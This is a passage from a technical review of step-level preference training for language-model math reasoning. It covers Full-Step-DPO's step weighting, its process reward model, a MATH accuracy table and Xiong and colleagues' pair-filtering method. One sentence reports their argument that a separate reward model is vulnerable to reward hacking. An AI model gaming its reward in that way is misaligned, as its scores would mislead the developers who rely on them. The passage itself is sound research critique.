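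Training therefore encourages high-scoring steps more in a preferred solution and discourages low-scoring steps more in a rejected one. Suppose the PRM gives candidate C's steps scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With the group's setting of γ = 0.5, their weights as a rejected solution are 0.19, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30. This only mildly corrects the flaw in URSA's step-level variant, which penalized C's correct steps most. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can have more than e^0.5, or 1.65, times the weight of another.

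The PRM's training labels are very easy to produce. Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step right or wrong according to the solution's final answer, so all of candidate C's steps count as wrong. The scorer can still learn that some steps appear more often in successful solutions, but no label identifies where an error occurred. Using labels from sampled completions, which take more compute, changed best-of-15 accuracy by only about a point.

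The table shows accuracy on MATH, with one answer per problem.

| Base model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO scores 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Step-DPO on the two weaker models, and 0.3 and 0.5 points higher on the two stronger ones. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of up to 0.7 points, so the differences on the stronger models could easily be due to chance.

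The DPO column is a poor baseline because the fall from 53.9% to 20.0% suggests that training broke down, not that whole-solution pairs are useless for training. Full-Step-DPO may avoid this partly because its step weights add up to 1 in each solution. Even if those weights were equal, its updates would be smaller than ordinary DPO's by a factor equal to the number of steps.

The PRM can still be used after training to choose the best of N solutions. On grade-school problems, this often beat majority voting for the two weaker models but did worse for the two stronger ones. For Qwen2-7B-SFT, Full-Step-DPO raised accuracy on these problems from 88.3% to 89.3%. Majority voting then raised it to 93%, a larger gain than training gave, but it needs 15 solutions for every question.

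Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, collect new step pairs in each round. They argue that a separate PRM is vulnerable to reward hacking and needs repeated retraining, so they instead compare two candidate steps using eight completions from each and a learned critic that estimates a partial solution's chance of success. For two of their four benchmarks, a smaller model writes the completions to save time.

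They keep a pair only if the logarithms of the estimated success rates differ by more than 0.4, which means one rate must be at least about 1.5 times the other. This filter is still lenient for small samples. If each estimate were just the fraction of eight completions that succeeded, a pair of steps that both had a true success rate of 50% would pass about half the time. The critic should reduce this noise, but it is close to a PRM, since both predict success from an unfinished solution.

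Xiong and colleagues report that their system is more accurate than strong reinforcement learning and preference-training baselines. But the system also has a separate planner that describes each step before the model writes it, and both planner and model first learn from about 80,000 examples based on a stronger model's reasoning. One baseline, SimpleRL, applies outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so the accuracy gap between it and their system doesn't measure the benefit of step pairs alone.
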